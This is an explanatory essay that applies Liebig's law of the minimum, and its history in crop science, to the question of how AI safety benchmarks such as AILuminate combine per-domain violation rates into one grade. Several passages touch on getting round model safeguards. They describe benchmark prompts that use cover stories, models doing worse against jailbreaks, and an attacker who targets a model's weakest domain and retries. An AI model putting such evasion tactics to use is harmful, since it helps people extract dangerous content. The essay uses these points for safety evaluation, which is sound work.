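# Liebig's Law of the Minimum and the Aggregation of AI Safety Scores

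## Limiting factors in crops and overall scores in AI safety tests

Liebig's law of the minimum is the agricultural principle that a crop's growth depends on whichever necessary nutrient is scarcest relative to the crop's need, not on the total amount of nutrients in the soil. If a field has plenty of nitrogen but too little phosphorus, adding phosphorus will help the crop grow, but adding nitrogen won't. Agronomists call the scarce nutrient the limiting factor, meaning the only input whose increase would raise output.

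People who test AI models for safety have a similar problem. They score a model separately in several domains (areas such as weapons, self-harm or privacy), but whoever decides whether to release or buy the model would like a single number, such as an average. A model that does well in eleven domains and badly in the twelfth can still have a good average, and it is hard to say whether it is a fairly safe model with a flaw or an unsafe one. If safety works the way crop growth does in Liebig's law, the result in the twelfth domain determines how safe the model is.

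### Sprengel, Liebig and the barrel

Carl Sprengel, a German agronomist and chemist, published the law of the minimum before Justus von Liebig did, so it should be named after Sprengel, or at least after both men. *On the Origin of the Theory of Mineral Nutrition of Plants* (van der Ploeg, Böhm and Kirkham, 1999) documents Sprengel's priority from the early German literature. Most agronomists of the 1820s believed that plants lived on extracts of humus, the decayed organic matter in soil. Sprengel analysed those extracts, found nitrates, sulfates, chlorides and phosphates in them, and concluded that these salts were the real nutrients.

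The law itself turns up in an article of 1828, in a discussion of common salt as a fertiliser. Farmers had found that salt helped some fields and did nothing for others. Sprengel's explanation was that the disappointing fields either had enough salt already or lacked something else. A plant that needs 12 substances, he wrote, will not grow if one is missing and will grow poorly if one falls short of what the plant requires. (Tang and Riley (2021), in *Finding Liebig's law of the minimum*, put the law as early as 1826. On van der Ploeg and colleagues' account, that was the year of Sprengel's attack on the humus theory, and the law came two years later.)

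Liebig was a far more famous chemist than Sprengel. His 1840 book made the mineral theory of plant nutrition widely known but did not specifically discuss the law. He set the law out in 1855, in three parts. First, soil that lacks one necessary constituent is barren for every crop that needs it, even if all the others are present. Second, under the same atmospheric conditions, yields rise in proportion to the minerals in the manure. Third, adding more of the same minerals to soil already rich in them will not raise the yield. Van der Ploeg and colleagues date Liebig's first clear formulation of the law to 1862, more than three decades after Sprengel's. They attribute Liebig's success to his fame, his polemical style and good timing, since people on both sides of the Atlantic were worried about worn-out soils and the threat of famine.

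The usual picture of the law is a barrel with staves of unequal length. A 1912 soils textbook credited this image to a Dr. Dobenecks. In *Liebig's Law*, Schneeberger (2010) explains that the staves are the nutrients and the liquid is the crop yield. The liquid runs out over the shortest stave, so lengthening any other stave does not let the barrel hold more.

As a formula the law is

$$y = \min(f_1(x_1), \ldots, f_n(x_n))$$

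Here $x_i$ is the supply of nutrient $i$, $f_i(x_i)$ is the yield that this supply would allow if nothing else were short, and $y$ is the yield the farmer actually gets. The law compares the yields $f_i(x_i)$ rather than the supplies $x_i$ because a kilogram of nitrogen and a kilogram of zinc are not comparable amounts to a plant. In *Law of the Minimum Paradoxes*, Gorban, Pokidysheva and colleagues (2009) state that the law requires the factors to be on a common scale so that the worst can be identified. Tang and Riley use a curve that rises and then flattens, $f_i(x_i) = k/(1 + K_i/x_i)$, where $k$ is the maximum growth rate and $K_i$ is the supply at which growth reaches half of that maximum.

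Take an invented field with enough nitrogen for 8 tonnes of grain per hectare, enough phosphorus for 5 and enough potassium for 6. The law predicts 5 tonnes. Doubling the nitrogen leaves the prediction at 5. Doubling the phosphorus raises it only to 6, because potassium then becomes the limiting factor. The average of the three figures is about 6.3 tonnes, a harvest that this field would not give under the law with any amount of extra nitrogen. (Real plants are less tidy, and later plant scientists revised the law a good deal.)

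### How a benchmark turns answers into a grade

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts and a procedure for scoring the answers. AILuminate, a benchmark for chatbots, is a convenient example because its developers documented the procedure in detail. It comes from MLCommons, a nonprofit association of companies and researchers that builds standard tests for AI. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of the benchmark.

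The official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 domains, called "hazard categories". Five concern physical harm: suicide and self-harm, violent crime, sex-related crime, the sexual exploitation of children, and indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas. Another five cover hate, defamation, nonviolent crime, and breaches of privacy or intellectual property. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice, are hazards only in some settings. Some prompts imitate a naive user who asks outright for something harmful, and others imitate a user who knows a little about AI safeguards and adds a cover story, such as being a safety researcher. MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret so that developers cannot train their models to pass this test.

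Software sends each prompt to the model and records one reply. Several other language models then together judge whether the reply violates a written standard for that domain. For instance, a reply may describe chemical weapons but must not enable, encourage or endorse making them. In the specialised advice domain, a reply violates the standard if it gives medical, legal, financial or electoral advice without a disclaimer. The violation rate is the share of replies that violate the standard.

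MLCommons grades a model by comparing its violation rate with that of a reference system, built from the two best-scoring small models with openly available weights. A model is "Very Good" if its rate is less than half the reference's, "Good" if it is similar, "Fair" if it is more than 1.5 times the reference's, and "Poor" if it is more than three times the reference's. If the reference violates the standard in 2% of its replies, a model at 0.8% is Very Good, one at 2.5% is Good and one at 7% is Poor. "Excellent" requires a violation rate of about 0.1% or lower, regardless of the reference's rate. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists overall grades for 15 systems from around 2024: four Very Good, eight Good, two Fair, one Poor and none Excellent.

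Each model receives a grade for every domain and one overall grade. MLCommons calculates the overall grade the same way, using all 12,000 replies at once.

Two weaknesses in this procedure affect any attempt to find a model's weakest domain. First, the judge makes mistakes. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) reports a check of the trial version, which used a single judge model. Human annotators agreed with the judge on only 358 of 660 replies it had flagged as unsafe, and found 88 unsafe replies among 660 it had passed. For version 1.0, MLCommons moved to the jury and tuned it to miss as few violations as possible, accepting more false alarms. Second, a violation counts against the domain of the prompt, even when the harm belongs to another domain. As Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge, if a prompt about defamation draws out help with a fraud, the defamation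 score falls.

A model's grade also depends on how hard testers try to make it fail. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several frontier models earned Good or Very Good on AILuminate under ordinary use, but every model tested did worse against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards.

### Three ways to get one number

A domain score is one minus the violation rate, so higher is safer. For example, a model that violates the standard in 3% of its privacy replies scores 0.97 on privacy. An aggregation rule is the formula that combines domain scores into one overall score. Here is an invented model with four domains.

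| Domain | Prompts | Violations | Violation rate | Domain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 6,000 | 60 | 1% | 0.99 |
| Weapons | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 0.98 |
| Privacy | 2,000 | 60 | 3% | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 1,000 | 180 | 18% | 0.82 |

The simple mean of the domain scores counts each domain equally, which gives (0.99 + 0.98 + 0.97 + 0.82) / 4 = 0.94.

The pooled average uses the violation rate across all prompts, regardless of domain. There are 320 violations in 10,000 replies, a rate of 3.2%, which gives a score of 0.968. This is higher than the simple mean because the model scores best in the hate domain, which supplies 60% of the prompts.

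The minimum rule sets the overall score equal to the lowest domain score, which is 0.82.

The same 10,000 replies therefore give an overall violation rate of 3.2%, 6% or 18%, depending on how the domain scores are combined. Both averages let a high score in one domain make up for a low score in another, but the minimum rule does not. If the model became perfect on hate, weapons and privacy, its score under the minimum rule would still be 0.82.

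The gap between the two averages comes entirely from the prompt counts, which can be an accident of how people wrote the test. In MLCommons' trial version, 27,250 of the 43,090 prompts concerned hate, because the writers used templates and filled in the names of many different groups. Suicide and self-harm had 1,810. The published violation rates for the reference model ran from 0.3% on weapons to 3.0% on sex-related crimes, and the overall figure was 1.2%, close to the 1.3% for hate. Version 1.0 has 1,000 prompts in every domain, so the pooled average and the simple mean coincide. (MLCommons also changed the rule between the versions, from the lowest domain grade to the pooled average.)

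### What "safety tracks the weakest domain" could mean

The question of whether a model is only as safe as its weakest domain could mean any of three things, and answering one does not answer the others.

The table cannot show whether the lowest score, 0.82, is a better guide than 0.94 to how much harm the invented model would do. That depends on where the model is used and how bad a typical violation is. An 18% violation rate on self-harm is alarming in a companion app for teenagers but probably matters very little in a program that sorts invoices. A missing disclaimer and a usable recipe for nerve gas each count as one violation in their own domains, and no aggregation rule can recover this difference in severity from the rates alone.

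A table of domain scores is enough to calculate whether the lowest score ranks the models in it differently from the mean. For example, suppose a second invented model scores 0.93 in all four domains. The first model ranks higher on the simple mean (0.94 against 0.93) and the pooled average (0.968 against 0.93), but lower under the minimum rule (0.82 against 0.93). Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, found such reversals among real models on public leaderboards. A reversal shows that the choice of rule affects the ranking, but not which ranking is the better guide to harm.

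The remaining possibility is that improving only the weakest domain makes the whole safer, and that work on the other domains is wasted. Sprengel's law made the same kind of claim about crops. Sprengel wanted to explain why farmers who spread salt on their fields sometimes saw no benefit, and the International Potash Institute still states that while one growth factor is limiting, improving any other has no effect. The lowest $f_i(x_i)$ is a good summary of a field only to the extent that this claim about fertiliser is true.

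Suppose the developers of the first hypothetical model can do only one of two projects. They can cut self-harm violations from 180 to 20, or remove every violation in the other three domains and leave self-harm violations at 180.

| | Simple mean | Pooled average | Minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.94 | 0.968 | 0.82 |
| After work on self-harm only | 0.98 | 0.984 | 0.97 |
| After work on everything else | 0.955 | 0.982 | 0.82 |

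Developers who care only about the pooled average have almost no reason to prefer one project to the other. Under the minimum rule, the second project does not raise the overall score at all, much as extra nitrogen does not raise the yield of a field short of phosphorus.

The weight of a harvest does not depend on any formula, so an experiment could have proved Sprengel wrong. An overall safety score, however, depends on the formula used to combine the domain scores. Under the minimum rule, improving the stronger domains cannot raise the overall score, by definition. To find out whether such improvements make a system safer, researchers would need to measure an outcome separately, such as harm to users, and see whether it changes when a single domain improves.

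Developers would also have to improve one domain without disturbing the others, which may be harder with a model than with a field of crops. Stanford HAI cites recent studies in which training a model to improve one broad property, such as privacy or safety, consistently made others worse, such as fairness or accuracy. Those properties are broader than the domains of a safety benchmark, so the result may not apply to those domains. If it does, a developer who raises the lowest domain score could lower another at the same time.

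## How plant scientists tested and revised the law of the minimum

Under the law of the minimum, yield rises in proportion to the scarcest nutrient and does not respond to any other. Agronomists revised both claims between 1895 and 1918. The first revision, that each added unit of a nutrient raises yield by less than the one before, has held up well. Scientists still argue about whether yield responds only to the scarcest nutrient, which is the claim that would carry over to a minimum rule for safety scores.

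### Mitscherlich's curve and Baule's product

In the late nineteenth century, the agronomist Liebscher ran many experiments with nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium. He found that the scarcest input does more for the yield the closer the other inputs are to their best levels, and published this in 1895 as the "law of the optimum" (summarised by Dhanoa, Sanderson and colleagues in *Overview and Application of the Mitscherlich Equation and its Extensions*). This is a problem for the law of the minimum, under which a surplus of potassium cannot make a kilogram of phosphorus more effective.

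Eilhard Alfred Mitscherlich (1874–1956), who taught crop and soil science in Königsberg, developed the formula that most later work starts from. People sometimes credit the chemist Alexander Mitscherlich by mistake. Eilhard Mitscherlich seems to have thought of the formula as an improvement on Liebig's law rather than a refutation. Blume and Kaltofen (2013), in *Die Bedeutung von Eilhard Alfred Mitscherlich für die Entwicklung der Bodenkunde*, reproduce the contents of his soil science textbook, which begins with Liebig's law and then gives Mitscherlich's own as its quantitative form.

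Mitscherlich assumed in 1909 that a little more of a nutrient raises the yield by an amount proportional to the gap between the present yield and the highest possible one:

$$\frac{dy}{dx} = c(A - y)$$

Here $x$ is the supply of the nutrient, $y$ is the yield, $A$ is the maximum yield, and $c$ measures how efficiently the crop uses the nutrient. Dividing both sides by $A - y$ and integrating gives $\ln(A - y) = \ln A - cx$ for a crop that yields nothing without the nutrient, and therefore

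$$y = A(1 - e^{-cx})$$

The curve climbs steeply at first, then flattens, and never reaches $A$. (The version that Dhanoa and colleagues attribute to Liebig rises in a straight line and then abruptly levels off.) Each increase of $(\ln 2)/c$ in the supply halves the remaining gap between the yield and $A$. Agronomists call this amount a Baule unit, after a colleague of Mitscherlich's. If the maximum is 8 tonnes per hectare, one Baule unit gives 4 tonnes, two give 6, three give 7 and four give 7.5.

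In 1918 Baule extended the formula to several nutrients by multiplying the curves together:

$$y = A(1 - e^{-c_1x_1})(1 - e^{-c_2x_2})\cdots(1 - e^{-c_nx_n})$$

This is the Mitscherlich-Baule formula. Dhanoa and colleagues give the example of a soil with two Baule units of nitrogen and three of phosphorus. The nitrogen alone would allow 75% of the maximum yield and the phosphorus alone 87.5%. The formula multiplies these to predict about 66%, whereas the law of the minimum predicts 75%. The two formulas also predict different gains from one more unit of either nutrient.

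| Soil | Mitscherlich-Baule | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units of nitrogen, 3 of phosphorus | 66% | 75% |
| 3 units of nitrogen, 3 of phosphorus | 77% | 87.5% |
| 2 units of nitrogen, 4 of phosphorus | 70% | 75% |

Nitrogen is the scarcer nutrient here, and adding it helps more under both formulas. But under Mitscherlich-Baule, adding phosphorus helps too. Mitscherlich stated explicitly that increasing any factor that is below its optimum can raise the yield, whether or not it is the scarcest. The product form keeps one part of Sprengel's original claim. If a necessary nutrient is completely absent, one of the brackets is zero, so the yield is zero no matter how much of anything else is added.

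When the curves are multiplied, two fertilisers together also raise yield by more than the sum of their separate gains. Schneeberger (2010), in *Mitscherlich's Law*, shows that the yield with both equals the yield with the first alone times the yield with the second alone, divided by the yield with neither. A hypothetical field might yield 3 tonnes unfertilised, 4.5 with nitrogen alone and 4 with phosphorus alone. Adding the gains of 1.5 tonnes and 1 tonne to the unfertilised yield gives 5.5 tonnes, but the formula gives 4.5 × 4 / 3 = 6 tonnes.

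Mitscherlich's curve never turns downwards, although Dhanoa and colleagues cite experiments from 1964 in which too much nitrogen or potassium harmed the crop (too much phosphorus did not). Mitscherlich and Gericke published a verification based on more than 27,000 German field tests, but van der Paauw responded with a critique, *Critical Remarks Concerning the Validity of the Mitscherlich Effect Law*.

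### The argument over corn

Whether nutrients can substitute for each other matters to anyone who buys fertiliser. If they can, a farmer facing expensive phosphorus can use a bit less of it, add more nitrogen, and get the same harvest. If Liebig was right, that swap reduces the harvest, and the best mix of nutrients for a given harvest doesn't depend on their prices.

Chambers and Lichtenberg (1994), in *A Nonparametric Approach to the von Liebig-Paris Technology*, separate the law's claim that nutrients do not substitute for each other from its claim that yield reaches a plateau. Many fertiliser recommendations came from polynomials, such as quadratic curves, which have neither feature and generally lead to advice to apply more fertiliser. The Mitscherlich-Baule function has a plateau but allows substitution. If Liebig's law fits yield data better than a polynomial does, that is fairly weak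 evidence for the law, because the plateau alone might explain the better fit.

Grimm, Paris and Williams ran an early test in *A von Liebig Model for Water and Nitrogen Crop Response*. They compared a minimum formula with the polynomials that earlier researchers had recommended for five sets of crop data. The minimum formula did better for wheat, corn and cotton, and the test was inconclusive for silage and sugar beets.

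The comparison with Mitscherlich-Baule is more informative, and reanalysing the same data changed its result. Frank, Beattie and Embleton used a well-known set of American corn trials to test three formulas. According to Chambers and Lichtenberg, the tests tended to reject the quadratic and the straight-line version of Liebig's law, but not Mitscherlich-Baule. The economist Quirino Paris then reanalysed the trials using a different version of the minimum, in which the yield that each nutrient allows follows a curve. His tests rejected the quadratic, the square-root polynomial and the straight-line Liebig formula at the 1% significance level, and Mitscherlich-Baule at the 5% level, but did not reject the curved minimum.

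*The von Liebig Hypothesis* (Paris, 1992) reports that the best of five alternatives for this corn was a minimum formula containing Mitscherlich curves. The yield that each nutrient allows follows a Mitscherlich curve, and the crop's yield is the smaller of the two. This evidence supports Mitscherlich's view that returns diminish and Liebig's view that one nutrient cannot substitute for another. *The Return of von Liebig's "Law of the Minimum"* (Paris, 1992) reaches the same conclusion about substitution from two experiments, one on corn with nitrogen and phosphorus and one on cotton with nitrogen and irrigation water. The minimum formula outperformed both a square-root polynomial and the Mitscherlich-Baule formula.

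This is a serious defence of the law. It uses real crops, compares the law fairly with the rival formula and applies tests designed for formulas that are not special cases of each other. But the defence is narrow, because the law's margin over Mitscherlich-Baule on the reanalysed corn was much smaller than its margin over the polynomials, and the result depended on the shape of the curves inside the minimum.

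Chambers and Lichtenberg's own data are little help in choosing between Paris's formula and Mitscherlich-Baule. They analysed three years of Maryland corn grown after various cover crops and found yield plateaus throughout, which they took as support for Paris's formula. But Mitscherlich-Baule predicts plateaus as well, and they acknowledge that the experiment could not test substitution because it varied only nitrogen.

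### Growth as a chemical reaction

All of these researchers chose formulas and then checked which one fitted. Tang and Riley instead asked which formula basic chemistry would lead one to expect. They started from the law of mass action, which states that the rate of a reaction is proportional to the concentrations of the substances that react. They treated a growing organism as if it were one large enzyme that has to pick up a unit of nutrient A and a unit of nutrient B before it can release a unit of new biomass. (This is obviously a drastic simplification of a plant.)

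The full equations are unwieldy, but three approximations give simple formulas. Write $a = A/K_A$ and $b = B/K_B$ for the two supplies, where $K_A$ and $K_B$ are again the supplies that would allow half of the maximum growth. Set the maximum growth rate to 1. Then

$$\text{synthesizing unit} = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1}{a} + \frac{1}{b} - \frac{1}{a+b}}$$

$$\text{additive} = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1}{a} + \frac{1}{b}}$$

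$$\text{minimum} = \min\left(\frac{1}{1 + 1/a},\ \frac{1}{1 + 1/b}\right)$$

In the synthesizing-unit model, which Kooijman proposed in 1998, a nutrient rarely detaches once the enzyme has bound it, and A and B can bind in either order. In the additive model, they can bind in only one order, so growth is slower. To get the minimum, Tang and Riley calculated growth from A assuming unlimited B, then growth from B assuming unlimited A, and took the smaller result.

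Each denominator can be read as the average time a workshop takes to make one item. Each item needs one delivery of A, one delivery of B, and a further unit of time for assembly. The average wait is $1/a$ for A and $1/b$ for B. In the additive model, the workshop orders B only after A has arrived, so the waits add up. In the synthesizing-unit model, it orders both at once and starts assembly when the second one arrives. Under the minimum, only the delivery with the longer average wait counts. This leaves out the effect of irregular deliveries, since the one that is usually faster sometimes arrives last. That happens more often the closer the two averages are.

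Here are the three models at several supplies, along with a fourth formula that simply multiplies the two single-nutrient curves, $\frac{a}{1+a} \times \frac{b}{1+b}$.

| $a$ | $b$ | Minimum | Synthesizing unit | Additive | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.488 | 0.444 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.500 | 0.497 | 0.474 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.667 | 0.632 | 0.571 | 0.533 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.333 | 0.250 |
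| 2 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.462 | 0.400 | 0.333 |

In the first row, A is the scarcer nutrient. More than doubling B, from 4 to 9, doesn't change the minimum and raises the synthesizing unit's value by less than 0.01. Doubling A instead raises the value of every formula by at least 0.12. Someone who believed in Liebig's law would correctly choose to add A and would hardly notice that the law was slightly wrong.

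In the last two rows, by contrast, the supplies start out equal. Doubling A alone does nothing under the law of the minimum, because B still limits growth to 0.5, but under the synthesizing unit it raises growth by about 15%. Someone relying on the law would wrongly conclude that adding A is pointless without also adding B.

Tang and Riley then fitted the three models to eight sets of measurements from two older publications. Two sets came from Droop, who grew an alga on varying amounts of phosphorus and vitamin B12. The other six came from Shaver and Melillo, who grew three marsh plants (a sedge, a grass and a cattail) in pots with varying amounts of nitrogen and phosphorus and harvested them after five and seven months.

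All three models fitted the algae almost equally well, with the minimum slightly ahead of the additive model and slightly behind the synthesizing unit. For the plants, the minimum fitted poorly, and worst for the cattails at the second harvest, while the other two models fitted well. The algal data give the law little support, though, because at least one nutrient was very scarce in most of those measurements, and the three models make similar predictions in that case. The plants had more comparable supplies of nitrogen and phosphorus.

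The minimum fit the algae well, but for one of the two algal groups it did so only with a maximum growth rate of 17.2 per day, compared with 4.15 in the synthesizing-unit model. For the cattails at the second harvest, the minimum's estimates of the half-maximum supplies of both nutrients were about one forty-fifth of the synthesizing unit's. Across the eight data sets, the additive model's estimates were within 20% of the synthesizing unit's in six cases, and the minimum's were in only two. This comparison assumes that the synthesizing unit is closest to the truth, an assumption Tang and Riley derived from theory and did not test separately. The minimum's poor fit to the plants does not depend on that assumption.

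They recommend that anyone who still wants to use the law of the minimum apply it to the nutrients inside the cells, as Droop did, rather than to the supply outside. Organisms store nutrients when they can and draw on them later, so the nutrient scarcest in the soil this week may not be the one limiting the plant's growth.

### Algae and bacteria in the laboratory

Eight data sets are a small sample, and a laboratory culture of a single species allows much better control than a pot of marsh plants. For *Independent Colimitation for Carbon Dioxide and Inorganic Phosphorus* (2011), Spijkerman, de Castro and Gaedke grew a green alga from acidic water at two levels of carbon dioxide and a range of growth rates, with phosphorus scarce throughout. They compared four formulas by AICc, a score that falls as the fit improves and rises with extra parameters, so lower is better. Multiplying the two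 single-nutrient curves scored −250, and taking the minimum of the two scored −245. Two other formulas, in which the uptake of one nutrient depends on the supply of the other, scored −246 and −198.

A difference of five points is evidence for the product, but the minimum also performed fairly well. Spijkerman and colleagues explain that this is because the shortage of phosphorus was considerably more severe than the shortage of carbon dioxide. They had to calculate the nutrient concentrations around the cells, which were too low to measure. Their second argument against the law seems weaker. In an enrichment experiment, growth increased 3.8-fold with extra phosphorus and 4.8-fold with extra phosphorus and carbon dioxide together, while extra carbon dioxide alone had no effect. This is roughly what Liebig would have predicted, because phosphorus limits growth first and carbon dioxide becomes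 limiting once the phosphorus shortage is over.

The same experiments suggest why organisms may not stay short of just one resource. Algae take in nutrients through transport proteins in the cell membrane, which has limited room for them. Cells with a high capacity to take up phosphorus had a low capacity for carbon dioxide, and vice versa. A cell that gives more room to the proteins for its scarcest resource will ease that shortage but worsen the others, until several limit its growth at once.

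Trautwein, Feenders and colleagues (2017) ran the largest of these laboratory tests, reported in *Non-Redfield, nutrient synergy and flexible internal elemental stoichiometry in a marine bacterium*. Seven experimenters spent five years growing about 1,300 cultures of one marine bacterium on 415 combinations of ammonium (a source of nitrogen) and phosphate. They calculated the median growth at each level of ammonium across all levels of phosphate, and at each level of phosphate across all levels of ammonium. For each combination, they used the smaller of the two medians as Liebig's prediction. The prediction matched the measurements only where nutrients were so scarce that growth was poor. At higher concentrations, the bacteria mostly grew more than predicted. Trautwein and colleagues attribute the extra growth to synergy, meaning that more of one nutrient helps the bacteria use another.

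That may be right, but the use of medians makes the result hard to interpret. The law's prediction should be based on the growth each nutrient would allow if nothing else were short. A median underestimates that growth because it includes flasks that were short of something else. For example, when a flask is rich in both nutrients, the median for its ammonium level is too low because other flasks with that level had very little phosphate. The median for its phosphate level is too low because other flasks had little ammonium. The prediction is the smaller of these two medians, so the bacteria in the rich flask would grow more than predicted even if the law were exactly true. At least part of the apparent synergy could come from this.

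Warsi and Dykhuizen (2017), in *Evolutionary implications of Liebig's law of the minimum*, studied what happens when the organism can evolve. They grew populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* for 400 generations in vessels with a constant inflow of fresh medium. Four populations had little nitrogen, four had little magnesium, and four had little of both. When both nutrients were low, the unevolved bacteria behaved as Liebig would have expected. They reached the same density as with low magnesium alone, and the genes that respond to nitrogen starvation stayed inactive.

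But as the bacteria adapted to scarce magnesium, nitrogen began to matter. In three of the four vessels that were low in both, the leftover ammonium first rose and then fell, and in one it had dropped to zero by generation 400. The vessels varied a good deal, and in another the level later recovered. To test the explanation, Warsi and Dykhuizen built a strain with two mutations that help when magnesium is scarce. It was 4% fitter than its ancestor when only magnesium was low, but about 1% less fit when nitrogen was low as well. When both were low, its nitrogen-starvation genes were also more active than the ancestor's.

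Much as with the barrel, relieving one shortage exposed the next, although nobody added any magnesium. The bacteria got better at living without it, which made them vulnerable to a shortage that had not affected them before. Warsi and Dykhuizen conclude that the law holds in the short term, but that over the long term evolution should favour organisms limited by many substances at once. Gorban and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion from mathematical models.

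### Co-limitation outside the laboratory

Co-limitation occurs when two or more inputs restrict growth at the same time, so that adding either or both increases growth. The standard test compares four plots, which receive nitrogen, phosphorus, both or neither. In *Nutrient co-limitation of primary producer communities*, Harpole, Ngai and colleagues (2011) collected 641 such experiments from lakes, seas and land, and sorted them by which plots responded. They counted a plot as responding if it produced at least 38.5% more than the untreated one.

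| Result | One nutrient added alone | Both added together | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single limitation | Only one of the two helps | No further gain | 95 |
| Serial limitation | Only one of the two helps | A further gain | 141 |
| Simultaneous co-limitation | Neither helps | A gain | 114 |
| Independent co-limitation | Each helps | A gain | 65 |
| Some negative response | Varies | Varies | 95 |
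| No response | Neither helps | No gain | 131 |

The barrel picture predicts serial limitation, which is easy to mistake for co-limitation because adding both nutrients has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Harpole and colleagues found this synergy in 54% of the experiments, but synergy alone is not evidence against Liebig's law. They use co-limitation in the strict sense only for the simultaneous and independent types, which together make up 28% of the experiments. They therefore argue that a conservative reader should reject the law in at least one experiment in four.

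One in four may overstate the share of experiments that contradict the law. If nitrogen and phosphorus are equally short, Liebig's law predicts that adding either alone will not help but adding both will. Harpole and colleagues acknowledge that simultaneous co-limitation could be a special case of the law, though it does not fit the law's conventional definition. The law cannot explain independent co-limitation, which occurred in 65 experiments, or 10% of the total. Single and serial limitation together made up 236 of the 415 experiments that showed nutrient limitation, or 57%.

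The proportions also depend heavily on the 38.5% threshold. With a lower threshold, small gains count as responses and many more experiments fall into the independent group. Raising the threshold from 5% to more than 200% reduces the strict types' combined share from about 40% of experiments to about 25%. Their true share may be higher than any of these figures, because most experiments tested only nitrogen and phosphorus and would have missed a shortage of potassium or iron.

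These experiments also measured whole communities of plants or algae, whereas Sprengel and Liebig were writing about single crops. Suppose the grass in a meadow lacks only nitrogen and the clover lacks only phosphorus. Every plant follows Liebig's law exactly, yet adding either nutrient alone increases the meadow's total growth. Harpole and colleagues cite work by Danger and others showing that communities of competing species will become co-limited even if each species follows the law. So the 641 experiments in Harpole's study are better evidence against applying the law to ecosystems than against applying it to a single plant. This may partly explain why Paris's corn and cotton, with one crop to a field, fit Liebig's law so much better.

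In 73 experiments, at least one fertilised plot grew less than the untreated one, a result that neither Liebig nor Mitscherlich accounted for. In 59 experiments, the loss from adding one nutrient disappeared when the other was added too, so the cause was usually an imbalance between nutrients rather than simple poisoning. Harpole and colleagues connect this with Liebscher's law of the optimum, but they suspect that some of these cases are sampling error.

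### How much scarcer the scarcest input has to be

The minimum is a good approximation when one input is much scarcer than the others, but not when several are about equally scarce. The synthesizing-unit formula gives a rough estimate of the error. With the scarcest nutrient at half-maximum supply ($a = 1$), the minimum overstates growth by 25% if the second nutrient is equally scarce, 8% if it is twice as plentiful relative to need, 2.5% if it is four times as plentiful, and less than 1% if it is nine times as plentiful.

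The number of nutrients matters too. Tang and Riley also give the synthesizing-unit formula for more than two nutrients. It gives a growth rate of 0.24 when twelve nutrients, the number in Sprengel's original example, are all at half-maximum supply. The minimum still gives 0.50, because it depends only on the lowest supply and not on how many nutrients share it. Raising the supply of any one of the twelve would increase growth slightly under the synthesizing-unit formula but not under the minimum.

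Near-ties between the scarcest nutrients may be common, since plants and microbes direct resources toward acquiring whatever they lack most, which tends to even out shortages. A farmer whose soil has a tenth of the phosphorus the crop needs, and plenty of everything else, can follow Liebig's law and lose almost nothing. But if nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium are all at about two thirds of what the crop needs, the lowest of the three is a poor guide to the harvest and an even worse guide to which fertiliser to buy.

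## The case for grading a model by its weakest domain

The best reason for grading an AI model by its weakest domain is that somebody who wants to misuse the model can look for the domain where its safeguards are weakest. This reason has little to do with crops, since nobody picks out a crop's scarcest nutrient in order to harm it. Even for crops, the law of the minimum is accurate only when one nutrient is much scarcer than the rest.

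### A malicious user can choose the domain

Let $v_i$ be a model's violation rate in domain $i$, and let $s_i$ be the average harm done by one violation there, in some unit that makes the domains comparable. A user who puts a share $p_i$ of all requests into domain $i$ causes an average harm per request of $H$. The shares add up to 1, so

$$H = \sum_i p_i s_i v_i$$

$$\max_p H = \max_i s_i v_i$$

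The second line follows because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, and equals that term when all the weight is on it. A user who wants to do the most harm will therefore send every request to the domain with the largest severity-weighted violation rate. Improving the other domains does not reduce the harm this user can do.

Here is the four-domain model from the first section again, with invented figures for severity.

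| Domain | Violation rate | Harm per violation | Harm per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 1% | 1 | 0.01 |
| Weapons | 2% | 50 | 1.00 |
| Privacy | 3% | 2 | 0.06 |
| Self-harm | 18% | 5 | 0.90 |

Someone who spreads requests evenly over the four domains causes an average harm of 0.49 per request, and the malicious user causes 1.00. But the malicious user asks about weapons, where the model has its second-best score. Under the minimum rule as defined earlier, the model's overall score would be its 0.82 for self-harm, and the developers would work on the wrong problem. So the argument supports a minimum rule only if testers first weight the violation rates by severity, much as Liebig's formula compares the yield each nutrient allows rather than the amount of each nutrient.

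Severity matters even more if the user can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $v$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1 - (1 - v)^n$. At a violation rate of 2%, that is 87% after 100 attempts. At 18% it is practically 100%. The ninefold difference between the two rates has almost gone, and what remains is the difference in harm. (Real attempts are probably not independent, since a model that refuses one wording will tend to refuse similar ones.)

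The derivation also assumes a user who wants to do harm and does not care what kind. Many malicious users have a specific aim. Someone running a fraud has no use for a nerve gas recipe, however easy it is to get. If each malicious user has a fixed aim, the total harm they do is again a weighted sum over domains, and every domain counts. The argument is strongest for the rare person looking for any way to hurt a lot of people.

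The case for grading a model by its weakest domain also depends on safeguards differing in strength between domains, and they do. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) found that one leading model's safeguards were weaker in a single domain than across all the domains tested.

Part of the argument also applies to users who mean no harm. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* describes a trial benchmark with prompts written in the voices of typical, malicious and vulnerable users. All the vulnerable users' prompts concerned suicide and self-harm. A person in a crisis isn't looking for a model's weak point, but if all their requests fall in one domain, the model's good record on defamation doesn't help them. Many of the systems tested gave unsafe replies more often to the malicious and vulnerable users than to the typical ones. Testers who want a grade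 to hold for every user, whatever that user asks about, have to base it on the worst domain.

### Failures that undermine other results

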